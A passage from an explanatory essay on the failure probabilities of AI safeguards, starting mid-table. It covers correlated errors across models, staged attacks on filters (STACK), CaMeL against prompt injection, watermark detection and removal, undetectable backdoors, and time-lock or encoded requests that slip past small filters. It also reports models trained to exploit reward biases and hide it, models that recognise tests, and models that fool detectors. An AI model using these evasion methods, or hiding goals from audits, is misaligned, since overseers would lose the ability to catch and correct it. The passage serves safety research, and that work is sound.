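| Average failures per million, single program | 702 | 387 |
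| Average failures per million, vote of three | about 37 | 131 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

Voting in threes reduced failures about 19-fold for the students' programs but only threefold for the AI-written ones. The count of shared failures is misleading here. It makes the AI agents look more independent than the students because it treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which a dozen fail. Many of the AI-written programs failed on the same 419 inputs. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them. Programs in different languages and from different companies' models made this mistake.

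Voting was still worth doing. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times.

### Shared mistakes among language models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on 224 programming problems with 12 models, most of them small or a few generations old. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the prompt made little difference. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a backup would be most useful.

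Models share mistakes in other subjects too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

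In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weak models in the vote account for some of that gap, but if 15 models were each 80% accurate and erred independently, their majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

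For numerical estimates, averaging takes the place of voting. If n forecasters have errors of equal variance and correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the variance of the error by ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At 0.77, averaging three models reduces the variance by 15%, and averaging any number of models with the same correlation can't reduce it by more than 23%. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging three forecasters would reduce it by 53%.

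### Attackers look for the shared weakness

These correlations come from inputs that nobody chose in order to cause failures. An attacker can search for inputs that defeat every safeguard, so their rarity offers little protection.

An early study, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017), examined three combinations of defences for image classifiers, two of which had components designed to work together. An adaptive attacker defeated all three with only small changes to the images.

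Adding a different company's model as a second check gives limited protection, because attacks that beat one model often beat another. If attacks transferred to the checking model at the rates measured in the Gray Swan competition, it would stop only 19% to 56% of those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5. A strong model is a much better check on a weak one than the reverse, because attacks that beat weak models seldom beat strong ones.

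An attacker may also be able to defeat the layers one at a time. Suppose it takes about 50 attempts to get past each of the 23 filters. An attacker who has to beat them all at once needs about 50^23, or 10^39, attempts. If the attacker can tell which filter blocked a message, and can change the message to pass that filter while still passing the earlier ones, about 23 × 50 = 1,150 attempts are enough. Ian McKenzie, Oskar Hollinsworth and colleagues used this approach in *STACK* (2025) against a pipeline they had built with filters on a model's input and output. The pipeline stopped every attack in an ordinary test on catastrophic requests, but attacking its components in stages raised the success rate to 71%.

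### Why add layers anyway?

Ciphers also gain their strength from layers of weak parts, as Carlini pointed out in the Cognitive Revolution interview. Differential cryptanalysis, a classic attack on ciphers such as AES, tracks how a difference between two messages spreads through the cipher. AES replaces each byte using a fixed table, and a difference passes through the table in any particular way with probability at most 2^-6, or about 1.6%. The designers proved that any path a difference takes through four rounds involves at least 25 of these replacements. Multiplying the probabilities gives at most 2^-150 for any one path.

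This is almost the same calculation as for the 23 filters, but the designers had a better reason to multiply the probabilities. They chose the table and the mixing between rounds so that no path could avoid the 25 replacements. Secret key material also enters at every round, so it is reasonable to treat the steps as independent. Nobody has proved that an attack on a language model must get past each safeguard separately.

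Carlini thought that layered defences work in practice and would be acceptable if full robustness proves impossible, although a fundamentally different attack might bypass every layer. Layered defences can also make a successful attack less useful. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, described an experiment in which researchers tried to get a model to write database queries without setting off detectors inside the network. They could evade a single detector with little loss of quality, but when there was a detector at every layer of the network, the queries that evaded detection were poor.

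Measured gains from extra safeguards vary widely. In the tests described earlier, Anthropic's probes made successful coding attacks about three times rarer for Opus 5 but hardly helped Mythos 5, while its browser safeguards stopped every attack on Opus 5. If each new layer made successful attacks three times rarer, reducing the failure probability from 2^-9 to 2^-128 would take about 75 layers, but common-cause failures would almost certainly halt the gains long before that.

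A modest reduction in the failure rate can still matter a lot when the attacker has few attempts. Suppose a company closes an account after 100 attempted attacks, and the attempts are independent. With one filter that misses 2%, the attacker has an 87% chance of getting at least one attack through. With three such filters, the chance is about 2%, even if 1% of their misses are shared.

Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness than filters that read the same text. Against misuse of Opus 5 for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists classifiers that check conversations in real time, controls on who may be exempt from them, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, rapid responses to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. Theft of the weights could still defeat several of these safeguards at once, because the thief could run the model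 without the classifiers or exemption controls, and Anthropic's responses to new jailbreaks would not reach the stolen copy. Anthropic judges that, with all these measures in place, the catastrophic risk is "low but still not negligible".

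## Which alignment-relevant properties could carry a cryptographic-grade number?

A few alignment-relevant properties can have failure probabilities as low as those in cryptography. For each, the guarantee comes from something much simpler than the model, such as a secret key, a short checking program or ordinary software that limits what the model can do, and it holds however badly the model behaves. No such mechanism guarantees honesty, harmlessness or the absence of hidden goals.

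### What a property needs

A property can have a failure probability only if a fixed rule determines, in every case, whether a failure occurred. "The two computers hold different keys" is such a rule, but "the answer is harmful" isn't, because careful graders disagree about which answers are harmful.

There also has to be a reason to expect a tiny probability that doesn't come from counting failures. One possible reason is randomness that the designer controls, such as the noise in ML-KEM or the random bases in the Miller–Rabin test. Another is a certificate that a trusted program can check for each output. A designer can also enforce the property by placing ordinary software between the model and the world, which refuses any action that breaks the rule. (Researchers can verify a network directly too, but so far only for small networks or simple properties.)

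With any of these, nobody has to understand the model or predict what inputs it will receive.

### Proofs that a small program checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which people or models write mathematical proofs in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so the user doesn't need to trust the proof's author. If a model writes 999 wrong proofs and one correct one, the kernel rejects the 999 and the user loses only time. The kernel is deterministic, so if it has no bugs, the probability that it accepts a wrong proof is zero.

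Models can also write software together with a proof that it meets a specification. There is good evidence that such proofs prevent errors. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs in three years of feeding random programs to C compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found bugs only in the parts that the proof didn't cover, even after six years of processor time.

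The specification can still be wrong. If it requires only that a program's output be sorted, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. "This program never writes outside its own folder" is easy to state formally, but "this program does what the company needs" is not.

Kernels can also have bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, another proof assistant. Mathematicians rarely run into these bugs by accident. But training that rewards a model for accepted proofs also rewards it for exploiting a bug, so the risk may be higher than experience with human authors suggests. A second, independently written checker reduces it.

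### Permission checks outside the model

Suppose an agent can transfer money only if the order carries a 128-bit message authentication code, a tag that the account holder's software computes from the order and a secret key. If the method for computing tags is secure, an agent without the key can do no better than guess, and each guess works with probability 2^-128. That probability is the same whether the agent is acting on a planted instruction, a hidden goal or a simple mistake.

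The tag proves that somebody with the key approved the order, but not that they understood it. An agent could describe a transfer misleadingly when it asks for approval, and people who approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them.

Even a simple rule can have gaps. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini noted that a program that keeps a model out of password fields would miss any password box a website builds without the standard marking.

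CaMeL applies this approach to prompt injection. Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, including Carlini, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Imagine that a user asks an agent to look up a client's address in some meeting notes and email the client a contract. CaMeL divides the work as follows:

1. A first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address, fetches the contract and sends it.
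2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address. It has no access to tools, so it can't send anything itself.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every piece of data with its origin and with who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. The policy might allow the contract to go only to people who already have access to it.

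Instructions that an attacker plants in the notes never reach the first model, so they can't add a step to the program. They might cause the second model to extract the attacker's address, but the policy would then block the email or refer it to the user.

A conventional sandbox gives weaker protection here. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still make the model send out sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL's checks instead depend on where the data in each message came from.

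The protection costs some usefulness. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

CaMeL does not protect against harm that the policy allows. For example, a planted instruction can make the second model write a false summary, and the user may act on it. A carelessly written policy can also let an attack through. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, the interpreter runs a restricted form of Python whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to give strong guarantees about where information flows. An attacker might, for example, learn something about private data from whether a program stops with an error.

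If CaMeL's interpreter and policies are correct, the probability that it takes an action the policies forbid is zero, rather than a small positive number like 2^-128. Engineers can inspect the interpreter and policies far more easily than they can inspect a language model.

### False accusations by a watermark detector

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that someone with a secret key can detect. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes one that users without the key can't notice if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The rate at which a detector wrongly flags unwatermarked text can be made cryptographically small, but the rate at which it misses watermarked text can't.

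Their simplest scheme has the model write complete answers until one has a keyed hash of b zeros. The detector checks for those zeros, so it falsely flags a text with probability 2^-b. But the model has to write about 2^b drafts per answer. A false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000 takes around 1,000 drafts, and a rate of 2^-128 is infeasible.

The main scheme avoids redrafting. It treats text as a string of bits, about 17 per token for GPT-4. An ordinary model can output 1 with probability p by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and outputting 1 if u is at most p. The watermarked model does the same for the first part of the answer, then computes u from the secret key and that first part instead of drawing it at random. The computed numbers look random to anyone without the key.

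Someone with the key can recompute the value of u for each bit. The detector gives each bit a score of ln(1/u) if the bit is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. In text written without the key, u is independent of the bit, and the score averages 1. In watermarked text, a 1 tends to occur when u is small, so scores are higher. On average, they exceed 1 by ln 2 (about 0.69) times the bit's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's choice was.

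The watermark's starting position is unknown, so the detector tries every position. It flags the text if the total score for the n bits after some position exceeds n + λ√n, where λ is the security parameter. Christ and colleagues proved that the probability of a false alarm at each position is at most (4/5)^λ.

For an answer of 1,000 tokens, or 17,000 bits, the total false positive probability is at most 17,000 × (4/5)^λ, which falls below 2^-128 at λ = 442. But the score would then have to exceed its average by 442 × √17,000, or about 57,600. Even completely random text would typically exceed it by only about 11,800, so the detector would practically never flag an answer of this length.

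The bound of (4/5)^λ is convenient but very loose. It follows from a sharper inequality in the proof, which allows a separate threshold for each value of n. For 17,000 bits, a threshold 11% (about 1,900) above the average is enough to keep the total false positive probability below 2^-128. A watermarked answer reaches this threshold if it contains about 2,700 bits of entropy, or 2.7 bits per token, which a short story may well have but a list of the kings of England won't.

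This is a much stronger guarantee than a measured rate because it applies to every text that doesn't depend on the key. Christ and colleagues note that detectors based on style are more likely to wrongly flag text by non-native English speakers. The probability here comes from the random choice of key, so it doesn't depend on the writer's style.

A detector can still miss watermarked text. A user can ask the model to put an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis, which disrupts the pattern. Christ and colleagues also proved that a user with a fairly strong form of access can remove any undetectable watermark with a number of queries proportional to the text's length. The absence of a watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

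The detector's owner must also keep the key secret, or the watermark becomes detectable. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) describes an alternative that embeds in the text a digital signature that anyone can check but only the developer can create.

### The δ of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. The developer clips each record's influence on training and adds random noise. For any possible outcome, the method guarantees that

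P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ,

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. (Here ε and δ have different meanings from those in the section on testing.) Roughly speaking, δ is the probability that the privacy protection fails altogether.

Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model from 2025, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^-10, or about 2^-33, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Developers choose how much noise to add, and a moderate increase can make δ much smaller. In the simplest case, where they add bell-curve noise to a single statistic, the noise needed grows with √ln(1.25/δ), so reducing δ from 10^-10 to 2^-128 would roughly double it.

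ε is the weak part of the guarantee. When ε is 2, a record can make some outcomes about 7.4 (e^ε) times as likely. The guarantee also covers only one sequence at a time, so a secret that appears in hundreds of sequences has much less protection.

This guarantee could help alignment by making it harder for an attacker to corrupt a model with records planted in its training data, but it weakens as the attacker plants more. For k planted records, the factor becomes e^(kε). In 2025, Anthropic and two British institutes found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. With 250 records and ε = 2, the factor is e^500, so the guarantee gives no protection.

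Coding errors can invalidate the calculation, as they can in cryptography. In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested a published program meant to train models with differential privacy. They found, with 99.99999999% confidence, that it did not meet its stated guarantee.

### Models that prove their answers

A formal proof is only one kind of certificate. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained models to convince a verifier that each answer is right. The verifier is an ordinary program written by people, and it can query the model before accepting or rejecting the answer.

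Soundness is a guarantee about the verifier, which accepts with probability at most s for every input, every wrong answer and every possible model. Verifiability is a different kind of guarantee, about the model. It is the probability that the model gives an answer and convinces the verifier, averaged over a stated input distribution.

Soundness can easily be cryptographic-grade. If a verifier relies on random questions and wrongly accepts half the time, repeating the exchange 128 times with fresh questions reduces the soundness error s to 2^-128. This bound holds even against a model that has unlimited computing power and knows how the verifier works, as long as it can't predict the questions.

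In the experiment, a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters calculated the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 48 and 18 the answer is 6, which the model proves by supplying −1 and 3, because 48 × (−1) + 18 × 3 = 6. The verifier checks that this equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 48 and 18 must also divide the left side of the equation, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer can't pass, so s is exactly zero.

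| Training method | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The best self-proving model failed to produce an accepted answer 4% of the time, so in one sense it was less reliable than the ordinary model. But the verifier rejects these failed answers, so the user can try again or use another method. With the ordinary model, the user doesn't know when an answer is wrong.

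Amit and colleagues point out that developers have since widely adopted a version of their reinforcement learning method that rewards models for answers a program can check. That training makes models more accurate, but it doesn't give them the verifier's guarantee, which applies to an answer only when someone runs a sound verifier on it.

In theory, verifiers exist for a wide range of problems, including every decision problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But the problem must have a precisely defined correct answer, which a question like "Should our hospital buy this scanner?" lacks. The paper's methods also require developers to train a separate model for each kind of problem.

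Zhang and Sedoc (2025) proposed using a person as the verifier instead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that their guarantees assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds. A real person who misunderstands a subject may be fooled in the same way in every round, and repetition then does little to reduce the chance of error.

### Honesty, harmlessness and hidden goals

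Honesty means not asserting what one believes to be false, so testing for it requires knowing what a model believes. Researchers can't yet read this reliably from a model's weights or activations. The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, instead takes a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief and compares it with the answer the model gives when lying would be useful. A contradiction between the two is a clearly defined failure that testers can count, but a model that tells the same lie both times passes.

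Training has a similar problem, which the Alignment Research Center described in 2021. Suppose a developer rewards a model for answers that human reviewers judge to be true. The model can earn the reward by reporting what it knows or by predicting what the reviewers will believe. Both strategies earn the same reward on every question that the reviewers get right, so the developer can't use the training data to tell which one the model learned. The strategies give different answers on questions that the reviewers get wrong, which is where people most need an honest model.

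Harmlessness is hard to define because harm depends on circumstances that aren't in the text. An explanation of which cleaning products make a toxic gas protects most readers and helps a few to hurt someone. Answers that are harmless on their own can also be combined to do harm. In 2024, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt had a weak model with few safeguards divide a malicious programming task into innocent parts, and passed the hard ones to a stronger model that would have refused the whole task. Together the models produced the malicious code 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than 3% of the time alone. A test that grades the stronger model's answers one by one might find no failures.

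The Alignment Research Center suggests a "catastrophe detector" as a working definition of failure. The detector, C, reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. C could be a team of language models that carefully investigate whether the output is suspicious. The developer searches for inputs that make C return 1 as often as possible, while training the model to trigger C as rarely as possible.

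Once C exists, the probability that it returns 1 is a perfectly well-defined number. But the probability that people care about is

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(C returns 1) + P(catastrophe that C misses).

Better estimation methods could make the first term arbitrarily small without affecting the second. The Center acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. Training against the detector could make this more likely, because fooling it earns the same reward as behaving well.

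A hidden goal is harder still to define, because the definition has to cover what a model would do in situations that have not occurred. Researchers usually avoid the problem by creating models whose goals they know. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded. The fourth team, which failed, could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

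### Backdoors that no test can find

Results in cryptography also show limits on what testing can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed how a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client could keep secret control of it.

Their simplest method uses digital signatures. The company adds a step that checks whether part of the input, such as the least significant digits of some numbers, contains a valid signature of the rest. If it does, the classifier returns whatever the company wants, and otherwise it works normally. Only the company can make valid signatures, so a client who sends test inputs would have to forge one to detect the added step.

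The client could truthfully report a failure probability below 2^-128 on almost any input distribution they chose. The company could still get the result it wanted by slightly altering any input, such as a loan application. The factors of RSA-2048, discussed earlier, would work as a trigger in much the same way.

An engineer who examines this classifier's structure will see the signature check, as TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) explains. The researchers therefore built a second kind of backdoor that stays hidden from a client who has the weights. In the paper's words, "no efficient distinguisher can determine whether the model has a backdoor". This version works for certain simple networks in which training leaves some randomly chosen weights fixed. The company chooses those weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Telling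 this distribution from the ordinary random one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

No efficient program can certify every robust classifier without sometimes certifying a backdoored one. Goldwasser and colleagues can produce a backdoored classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though a tiny change to any input can make it err. A trustworthy certification program must reject the backdoored classifier. If the program is efficient, it must also reject the robust one almost as often, since otherwise its decisions would distinguish the two.

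The result doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces such a backdoor by accident, and nobody has proved the stronger version for the way companies train language models. Goldwasser and three colleagues also showed in 2024 that, for some mathematically simple tasks, a user can remove a backdoor without finding it by replacing an input with several random-looking ones and combining the answers. This method extends the one Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld used on unreliable programs, and it too has no known version for chatbots.

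### Why a fast filter can't stop everything

Many companies put a filter in front of a language model to block dangerous requests. The filter is usually a much smaller model, because it has to run on every message without using much compute. In 2025, Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this difference in computing power can make the filter fail.

Their argument uses a time-lock puzzle, an encrypted message that anyone can open, but only by performing a long series of steps that extra processors can't speed up. An attacker puts a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The filter doesn't have enough time to open it, but the main model does, and answers the request inside. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some models, no filter much faster than the model itself can distinguish such prompts from harmless ones. The researchers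 also described a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is infeasible.

This is a theorem about what some models would do, and a developer could try to train a model not to solve puzzles for strangers. But simpler versions of the attack already work. Later in 2025, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues got past the protections of chatbots from Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral by encoding harmful requests so that the main model could decode them but a small filter could not.

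A company could give the filter as much computing power as the model, though this would be expensive. It could also monitor the model's internal activity, where the decoded request must appear at some point. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come only from filters outside the model. Their theorem rules out a general proof that a fast filter will stop every attack, but such a filter could still have a low measured failure rate against the attacks people currently use.

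### A single fact about the weights

For some kinds of misalignment, a failure rate is the wrong measure, even if it is measured perfectly. A company may run a million copies of a model at once, all with the same weights. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden goal that it would pursue if it could get away with it. Either all the copies have the goal or none do, so the 1% is a credence about one fact, not the share of copies that have the goal. Using one copy to check another provides little protection, because a hidden goal would be a common-cause failure.

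Many forms of misbehaviour have a meaningful rate. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that the model also gave hostile or deceptive answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. Testers can count such failures and estimate their rate more precisely by taking more samples.

Counting failures would not detect a model that behaved well in every test and in years of ordinary use, then acted on a hidden goal once it had enough access to succeed. Until then, its failure rate would be zero, the same as that of a model with no hidden goal. If both kinds of model are certain to pass a test, passing it is no evidence either way, so the expert's credence should still be 1% after a billion such tests.

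Tests can lower the credence if they would sometimes expose a hidden goal. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of exposing a hidden goal if there is one, independently of the other tests. The credence then falls from 1% to about 0.005% after 50 clean tests, and to 2^-128 after about 800.

But the second figure is not believable. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a model with a hidden goal would recognise every test of this kind and behave well in all of them. Then the credence can't fall below about 0.1%, or 2^-10, however many tests the model passes. As with cryptographic assumptions, the chance that the argument is wrong soon exceeds the probability it produces.

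Other kinds of evidence can lower this limit, but slowly. If an audit would catch three out of four hidden goals, as in Marks and colleagues' experiment, and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would reduce a 1% credence in a hidden goal to about 0.25%. That is about two bits of evidence, and a second audit using the same methods would add less.

Examining a model's internal activity may work better. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that the company had trained to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger. A simple measurement of internal activity ranked prompts with the trigger above prompts without it more than 99% of the time. The researchers warned that hidden goals that arise naturally might look different inside a model. Nobody has a collection of confirmed natural cases, so nobody can measure how often the method would miss one.

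## What failure probability would be a reasonable target?

A reasonable target depends on how often a failure could happen and how much harm people are willing to tolerate. For the most severe harms, plausible assumptions give targets from about 2^-15 to 2^-72 per interaction. That whole range is stricter than the best rates testers have published for leading language models, but far weaker than 2^-128.

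### From tolerated harm to a failure rate

Let N be the exposure, which is the number of occasions per year on which a failure could happen. Let c be the chance that a failure leads to real harm, and r the number of harmful events per year that people will tolerate. The failure probability on each occasion should then be at most

p = r/(N × c).

Suppose people have ten billion interactions a day with AI models, or 3.65 trillion a year, and every failure does harm. If we tolerate one harmful event a year, the failure probability can be about 2.7 × 10^-13, or 2^-42. If we tolerate one in a thousand years, it can be about 2^-52. At 2^-128, the same traffic would produce one harmful event in about 10^26 years, which is far more protection from random failures than anyone needs.

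People will disagree about r, but a factor of ten in r changes the target by only 3.3 bits. Someone who would accept only one event in a million years, instead of one in a thousand, needs a failure probability of about 2^-62.

The assumptions about N and c can matter more. Most interactions give a model no opportunity to cause a disaster. Suppose one interaction in a million is a request for help with a weapon capable of mass killing, and one in 100,000 of the people who get that help goes on to kill many others. At a failure rate of 2%, the model would help 73,000 times a year, and a mass killing would follow about every 16 months. Limiting mass killings to one every thousand years would require a failure rate of about 1 in 36,500, or 2^-15.

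That target is 37 bits weaker than 2^-52 but still about 500 times stricter than the 1.4% failure rate that Gray Swan measured for chemical weapons requests to GPT-6.2 Astra. It depends on a guess about c, which will probably rise as models improve, because their instructions will work more often.

Ordinary testing can't confirm most of these targets. By the rule of three, showing that an event happens at most once in T years takes about 3T years of full-scale operation without the event.

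### Attackers who keep trying

The calculation changes when people deliberately look for failures. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get help with such a weapon, each making 10,000 attempts, and one success in 100 leads to a mass killing. Limiting mass killings to one in a thousand years requires a success rate of at most 10^-8 per attempt, or about 2^-27. If the company closes each account after 100 attempts, and the attackers can't open new ones, the target rises to 10^-6, or about 2^-20.

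Detection can help as much as robustness. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the company notices each failed attempt with probability d and locks the attacker out. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

p/(p + (1 − p) × d).

With p at 1 in 10,000 and d at 1%, this is about 1%. Either raising d to 50% or reducing p fifty-fold would lower it to about 1 in 5,000.

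These figures are based on the assumption that each attempt is independent, but an attacker who finds a working method can reuse it or publish it. Success rates then rise sharply for everyone until the company fixes the weakness. For that kind of attack, how quickly the company notices and responds may matter more than the average success rate beforehand.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can run the model offline, where the developer can't stop them by closing an account. If an answer costs a tenth of a cent to generate, $10,000 buys ten million attempts. Keeping that attacker's chance of success to 1 in 1,000 would require a failure rate of about 2^-33 per attempt. In practice, even that rate would give little protection, because the attacker can alter the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse, which brings the failure rate close to 1. A developer who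 publishes weights therefore needs a target for what the model could help someone do without any safeguards, and has to meet it before release because nobody can recall the copies.

### Harm that people can undo

Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong file in one task out of 100. If restoring it from a backup takes ten minutes, the user loses an average of six seconds per task, which most users would accept. If there is no backup and the owner loses a 40-hour week of work, the same failure rate means an average loss of 24 minutes per task, which may be more than the agent saves. Making the agent 240 times more reliable would reduce that loss to six seconds, but making backups is much easier.

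The table collects the examples so far.

| Harm | Main assumptions | Target per occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Six seconds lost per task is acceptable | 2^-7 |
| Mass killing, after ordinary requests for help | 3.65 million requests a year; 1 success in 100,000 leads to deaths | 2^-15 |
| Mass killing, after determined attacks | 10 million attempts a year; 1 success in 100 leads to deaths | 2^-27 |
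| One disaster a year | Any of 3.65 trillion interactions could cause it | 2^-42 |
| One disaster in a thousand years | The same | 2^-52 |

### What engineers elsewhere aim for

Engineers in other industries have set numerical limits for rare disasters for decades. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed many of these limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* to draw lessons for developers of the most capable AI models. The table adds the top level of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that automatically shut down a chemical plant.

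| Setting | Event | Limit | As a power of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10^-9 per flight hour | 2^-30 |
| IEC 61508, top level, continuous use | Dangerous failure of the safety system | 10^-9 to 10^-8 per hour | 2^-30 to 2^-27 |
| IEC 61508, top level, occasional use | The safety system fails when needed | 10^-5 to 10^-4 per demand | 2^-17 to 2^-13 |
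| US nuclear reactors | Damage to the reactor core | 10^-4 per reactor-year | 2^-13 |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10^-4 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 10^-6 | 2^-13 and 2^-20 |

These limits need to be converted to the same units before they are compared. A machine that runs all year at the airliner limit of 10^-9 failures per hour has a failure rate of about 10^-5 per year. That makes the airliner limit 11 times stricter than the American reactor limit, although the raw numbers differ by a factor of 100,000. Copying aviation's number to AI would also be a mistake, because at 10^-9 failures per interaction, ten billion interactions a day would produce ten failures a day.

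A target also depends on how the event is defined. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites a limit of 10^-5 per hour for aircraft, which is 10,000 times higher than the 10^-9 in the table. The 10^-5 limit is a fatality rate, while the 10^-9 limit applies to a particular kind of failure in an aircraft's systems.

Aviation regulators derived their target of 10^-9 per flight hour from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these. For new designs to do no worse, all their system failures together could cause at most one accident per ten million hours. The regulators assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure, which leaves 10^-9 for each.

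No manufacturer can test an aircraft for long enough to confirm a failure rate this low. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail, combine the rates according to how the parts depend on each other, and look for events that could disable several parts at once. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

The aviation industry doesn't calculate a failure probability for software. Its software standard, DO-178C, lists up to 71 objectives for the most critical programs, such as tracing the code back to written requirements and testing every condition that affects a decision. A developer who meets them may use the program in an aircraft that has to satisfy the 10^-9 limit, but nobody claims to have shown that the program itself fails that rarely.

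IEC 61508 makes a similar distinction between random hardware faults, whose rate engineers calculate, and design mistakes, including software bugs, which they guard against by following prescribed methods. The lowest failure rate the standard allows designers to claim for a complex system is 10^-9 per hour, because that was thought to be about the limit of what anyone could achieve. If an interaction with a model lasts one minute, the target of 2^-42 is about 1.4 × 10^-11 per hour, which is about 70 times stricter than that limit.

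In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers list events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, and estimate the chance that each pump, valve and backup generator then fails. Past accidents provide a rough check on these estimates. Five reactors at commercial power stations have had major meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the American limit, although four of the five were in other countries. The three at Fukushima were not independent, because a single tsunami flooded the reactors' backup power supplies.

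Regulators also differ widely in how much harm they tolerate. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging from 10^-6 to 10^-11 per year, a gap of about 17 bits. British regulators treated 10^-6 as acceptable for transporting dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators required 10^-11 for tunnels and fixed installations.

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Shipping regulators instead estimated how much economic benefit airlines produce for each death, using revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. This would be hard to do for AI, because revenue would leave out much of the value of, say, a scientific discovery.

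A limit also depends on how finely regulators divide the risk. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, which is close to their sum. Similarly, a developer who lists eight ways for a model to cause a catastrophe would need to give each an average of one eighth of the total limit, making the average target three bits stricter than the total.

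### Proposals for AI

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, bases a limit for the risk of human extinction on the acceptable risk of a nuclear meltdown, which he puts at one in ten million per year. Because extinction would be far worse, he sets its limit between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year, and concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

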